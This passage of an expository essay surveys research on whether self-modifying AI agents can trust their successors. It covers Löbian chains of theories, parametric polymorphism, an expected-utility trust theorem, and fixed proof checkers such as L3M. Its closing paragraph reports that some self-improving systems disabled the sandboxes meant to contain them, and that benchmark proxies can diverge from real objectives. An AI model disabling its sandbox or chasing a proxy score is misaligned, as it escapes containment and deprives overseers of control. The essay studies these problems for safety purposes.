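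Raising n makes the axioms of T+n longer by only a few digits, because one program lists them for every n. To license its successor, an agent needs the soundness schema for one theory and does not have to reason through all the levels below. The designers must believe that the axioms of T are true, not merely consistent. If T were PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", then T+1 would already be inconsistent, because it would prove Con(T), which implies Con(PA).

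The finite chain has an advantage over the endless ones, because all its theories are true and each fully trusts the next. No endless computable chain has both properties.

The designers must choose the number of replacements in advance, and the agents cannot raise it. Each replacement also gives up some theorems, so an agent near the bottom of the chain might keep a slow or faulty checker rather than use up a replacement. People could restore the number of replacements by installing a new agent at T+10,000, but the arrangement would then depend on people being available and on a confidence in T that the agents cannot share.

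The finite chain does not explain why people who believe the axioms of T would accept T+10,001 as readily as T+10,000, or why their trust does not shrink each time they hand over a job. The number 10,000 is only a guess about how many replacements the job will need. Soares pointed out this gap in the explanation to Open Philanthropy's reviewer, but it gives an engineer with a bounded job no reason to reject the finite chain.

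*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also aims for trust in a successor only over a limited horizon. It cites the Löbian obstacle and gives up exact self-verification in favor of approximate trust.

### The price of a guard

In Christiano and Fallenstein's endless chain, the agent in generation n has to verify that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. This check takes little computation, because the text that n encodes is about as long as n written in binary, and the time to check a proof grows only moderately with its length. One million has 20 binary digits, which is less than three characters of ordinary text and too short to be a proof. Generation 10¹⁰⁰ would have to read about 42 characters. Visser's program tests every number up to n, so by generation one million it has to do a million tiny checks, which is still a small job for a computer.

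The guard in Łełyk and Walsh's chain for 1-consistency can take far longer to run, because the program has to find a witness for every Σ1 sentence that has a proof in the stronger theory S with a code of at most n. For large enough n, one of these sentences is the statement that the Goodstein sequence from 4 ends, and the program would have to count all the steps of that enormous sequence to find its witness. As n grows further, the search time outgrows the running time of every program that PA can prove always halts. However, no real line of agents would reach such large n, because even a proof of a few hundred characters has a code with hundreds of digits.

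A more serious limitation is that the agents cannot prove that every generation will be able to license the next. If the default is still available, the worst outcome is that some generation cannot license a successor and the default stays in place. The limitation matters more for actions that remove the default. Suppose filling a reservoir means somebody must maintain the dam forever, and each agent's hardware lasts ten years. The agent at T₀ can prove that the first million generations will be able to hand the work on. But to approve filling the reservoir, it must prove that the dam will hold every day, which requires proving that the handovers never stop. It therefore leaves the reservoir empty unless it can prove that the last agent would have time to drain it.

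Discounting makes this gap much less important. If the value of an outcome halves with each generation, everything after the millionth generation adds at most 1/2^1,000,000 of what the first generation could add, up to a small factor. An agent can then approve a plan if its proven advantage over the default is larger than this amount.

### One theory for every generation

Fallenstein also proposed a method, *parametric polymorphism*, that lets every generation use the same theory. The theory Tκ is PA with a new constant κ, which stands for some natural number. No axiom states which number it is. For each formula φ, Tκ has the axiom

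"if κ > 0, then for every x, if Tκ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, κ − 1)".

The axiom refers to provability in Tκ itself, which the diagonal lemma allows. It states that if κ is greater than 0, Tκ's theorems are true when κ is lowered by one in them. This does not lead to a contradiction through Löb's theorem, because Tκ cannot prove that κ is greater than 0.

The axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they hold trivially, because their condition fails. If they hold when κ is 5, then every theorem of Tκ is true when κ is 5. The axioms then also hold when κ is 6, because they require only that the theorems of Tκ be true with 5 in place of κ. The same reasoning leads from any number to the next.

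To use this theory, the agents need a goal that mentions κ. An agent performs an action only after proving in Tκ that the world will then be *safe for κ steps*, counting from the moment of the action. Suppose the agent considers building a successor that has the same theory and the same rule and will act one step later. It can reason in Tκ as follows:

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove, because the world only has to be safe for zero steps.
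2. If κ is greater than 0, the step in which the agent builds the successor is safe, as the agent can check directly.
3. The successor performs an action only if Tκ proves that the world will then be safe for κ steps.
4. By the axiom, the world will then be safe for κ − 1 steps after the successor's action.
5. With the step in which the agent builds the successor, that makes κ safe steps.

If the successor does nothing, the default keeps the world safe. The agent may therefore build it, and the successor may build another in the same way. No successor has a weaker theory than the agent that built it.

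The designers know that the axioms are true for every value of κ, so they can conclude that the world will be safe forever. The agent's argument shows only that the world will be safe for κ steps, and the agent cannot prove that κ is even at least 1. Soares explained in a forum discussion that such an agent thinks its line of successors might become inconsistent after step κ, but is indifferent to this because its goal covers only the first κ steps.

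Telling the agents more about κ brings the countdown back. Suppose the first agent has the extra axiom κ > 10,000. If its successor had the same axiom, the successor's proofs would assume κ > 10,000. After lowering κ by one, the first agent could use the conclusions of those proofs only if κ − 1 > 10,000, which it cannot prove. It can instead license a successor with the axiom κ > 9,999, and that successor can license one with κ > 9,998.

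The new axioms also add no strength to PA in ordinary arithmetic. Replacing κ with 0 turns every proof in Tκ into one that PA can reproduce, so the two theories prove exactly the same sentences that don't contain κ. By comparison, every theory in Christiano and Fallenstein's chain proves Con(PA). Designers can make up for the missing strength by choosing a stronger base theory.

Agents that reason in Tκ do press the button in Yudkowsky's story. If κ were greater than 0, the first agent could rely on its successor's proof that a later agent will press the button. But the first agent cannot rule out that κ is 0, so it presses the button itself.

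Parametric polymorphism suits goals that designers can divide into steps, such as keeping a dam standing, but not the goal of delivering a letter on some unspecified day. An extension with ordinals would let an agent delay choosing the deadline for a while. Soares's *Fallenstein's Monster*, one of the reports MIRI released after the December workshop, contains an early version of the technique. Another of those reports, by Fallenstein, concerns a version of parametric polymorphism in which mathematical strength does decrease. A separate attempt to let κ stand for an ordinal failed because the axiom lowers κ by one, and an ordinal such as ω has no immediate predecessor. Fallenstein and Soares later proposed model polymorphism, which replaces the unknown constant with a variable.

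None of the designers presented these constructions as plans for a real machine. Fallenstein told the critic in 2013 that nobody should literally use an unsound theory, and pointed to the chain of true theories as the better example. The agents take the first action they find that is provably better than a fallback, and Soares expected designers to eventually want agents that search more intelligently.

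### Trust without proof

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) replaces proof with expected utility. Its agent assigns probabilities to outcomes and chooses the action with the highest average value. The agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self when given the chance. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any agent reasoning this way would trust itself.

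The agent follows *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, and chooses the response that looked best before it made any observations. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays on heads and has no need to modify itself first. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse to pay, so before the flip it would want to modify itself into one that pays.

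One version of the theory chooses a complete policy, a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. There is a short proof that this agent has no reason to modify itself, assuming that outcomes depend only on what the agent does and not on how it decides. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it, so the modification gains nothing. Demski and his co-authors find this result unsatisfying because the agent never has to rely on a later decision it has not already worked out.

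Their main theorem therefore concerns a version that chooses each response separately. This version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with no memory of the first choice. It earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent expects to choose red on the other occasion, red looks best now, and it would profit from a modification that forced it to choose green. The theorem excludes such cases through one of its five assumptions:

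| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A modification fixes the response to one other observation, and that response cannot be a further modification. |
| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a response has the same value as making that response anyway. |
| Action coordination | The response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair of responses. |
| Knowledge of the decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow its rule, but need not know what the rule will choose. |
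| Faith in joint argmax | The agent values leaving one response to its later choice at least as highly as the best pair of responses it could name. |

The proof compares an agent that modifies itself to force a later response with one that does not. Fairness implies that forcing the response is worth no more than the best pair of responses. The assumptions about coordination and faith imply that this pair is worth no more than leaving the later response to the agent's own rule. The agent already expects to follow that rule, so it has no reason to force the response.

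This proof gives the agent some grounds for trusting a decision it cannot predict, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. Demski and colleagues compare faith in joint argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The limit on self-modification is even more restrictive here. When an agent builds a successor that then builds another, its modification leads to further modifications, so the theorem does not cover the endless lines of successors for which logicians built the chains.

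The theorem shows only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. The agent may still be indifferent, in which case it could either modify itself or not. Its trust also depends on its own probabilities, so an agent with badly mistaken beliefs could satisfy the theorem and still lead itself into disaster, whereas a proof in a true theory guarantees that its conclusion is true.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses the weakness about chess moves. It allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice by an amount ε, and shows that if the other assumptions hold exactly, self-modification can look better by at most ε. If the agent faces the same choices repeatedly and learns from the results, its average error can shrink towards zero. But the average can shrink even if some rounds have large errors, as long as those rounds become rare enough,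 and one such round may be enough for the agent to modify itself.

The result also needs conditions on how the agent's choices relate to each other. An agent can do without these conditions by exploring, which means trying every combination of responses infinitely often, though ever more rarely. That is a poor policy when mistakes cause large losses. In the register example, the agent would keep returning to 3 and 5 and lose $1,000 each time. The work leaves open what happens when a successor has its own reasoning system, as is usual in a line of agents.

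Demski has lost interest in approaches built around Löb's theorem. He thinks expected value describes agents better, and that researchers should try to prove properties of a whole system instead of requiring a proof for every action. In *coherent care*, he says he has many ideas for a further theorem but has trouble narrowing them down to an achievable next step.

### A top level that never changes

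A commenter on Demski's online description of his research programme asked whether designers could keep one upper level of a learning algorithm fixed and let everything below it become very powerful. For proof-based agents, this suggestion gives the collapse of the chain a practical use. If T₀ proves everything the later theories prove, the designers can keep a checker for T₀ running permanently. New programs send it their proofs, and it never has to accept one without checking it.

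*L3M* (2026) describes software of this kind for AI agents that write their own programs. Lean checks each program and admits it only if it contains no forbidden constants and its type rules out undeclared effects. A further check makes the program available only if its declared effects fit the agent's existing permissions. An admitted program can delegate work to other agents, but they operate under the same permissions. These checks control what a program can reach but do not establish that it will use its permissions well.

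*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives a general argument against towers of supervisors. If each supervisor can run arbitrary programs and modify itself in sufficiently disruptive ways, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a supervisor's verdicts will survive its next modification. Adding another supervisor of the same kind only moves the problem up a level. But the argument doesn't apply to a checker that never modifies itself. Such a checker also doesn't need to decide every case, because it can reject any change that comes without a proof.

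The harder problem is keeping the top level fixed in practice. Lean's developers had to repair two soundness bugs within a week in July 2026, and a rule against all upgrades would have left both in place. People can make such repairs without using the old checker to prove that the new one is sound, but then they have to remain in control of the checker. Agents also have to be able to reach a permanent checker, and it needs enough time to check their proofs. A spacecraft that must act before a reply could arrive would need a checker on board.

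Demski's objection concerns systems whose learned algorithms nobody understands. Such a system might contain an inner agent with its own aims regarding self-improvement, even if the outer learning algorithm stays the same. This is a strong objection to relying on a fixed learning algorithm, but it has less force against a fixed proof checker that controls every action, provided the designers can state the safety condition precisely and make the checker impossible to bypass. When those conditions hold, a permanent checker is a better choice than a chain, because nobody has to solve the problem of trusting the checker's successor.

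Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design, rewrites its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Other self-improving programs rely on tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program, judges changes by their results on benchmarks. This avoids the Löbian obstacle, because no program has to prove anything about its successor, but a test score is only a proxy for what the designers want. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that true performance can fall because the proxy differs from the real objective, even if the program never changes its goals. According to *L3M*, some self-improving systems have disabled the sandboxes meant to contain them.
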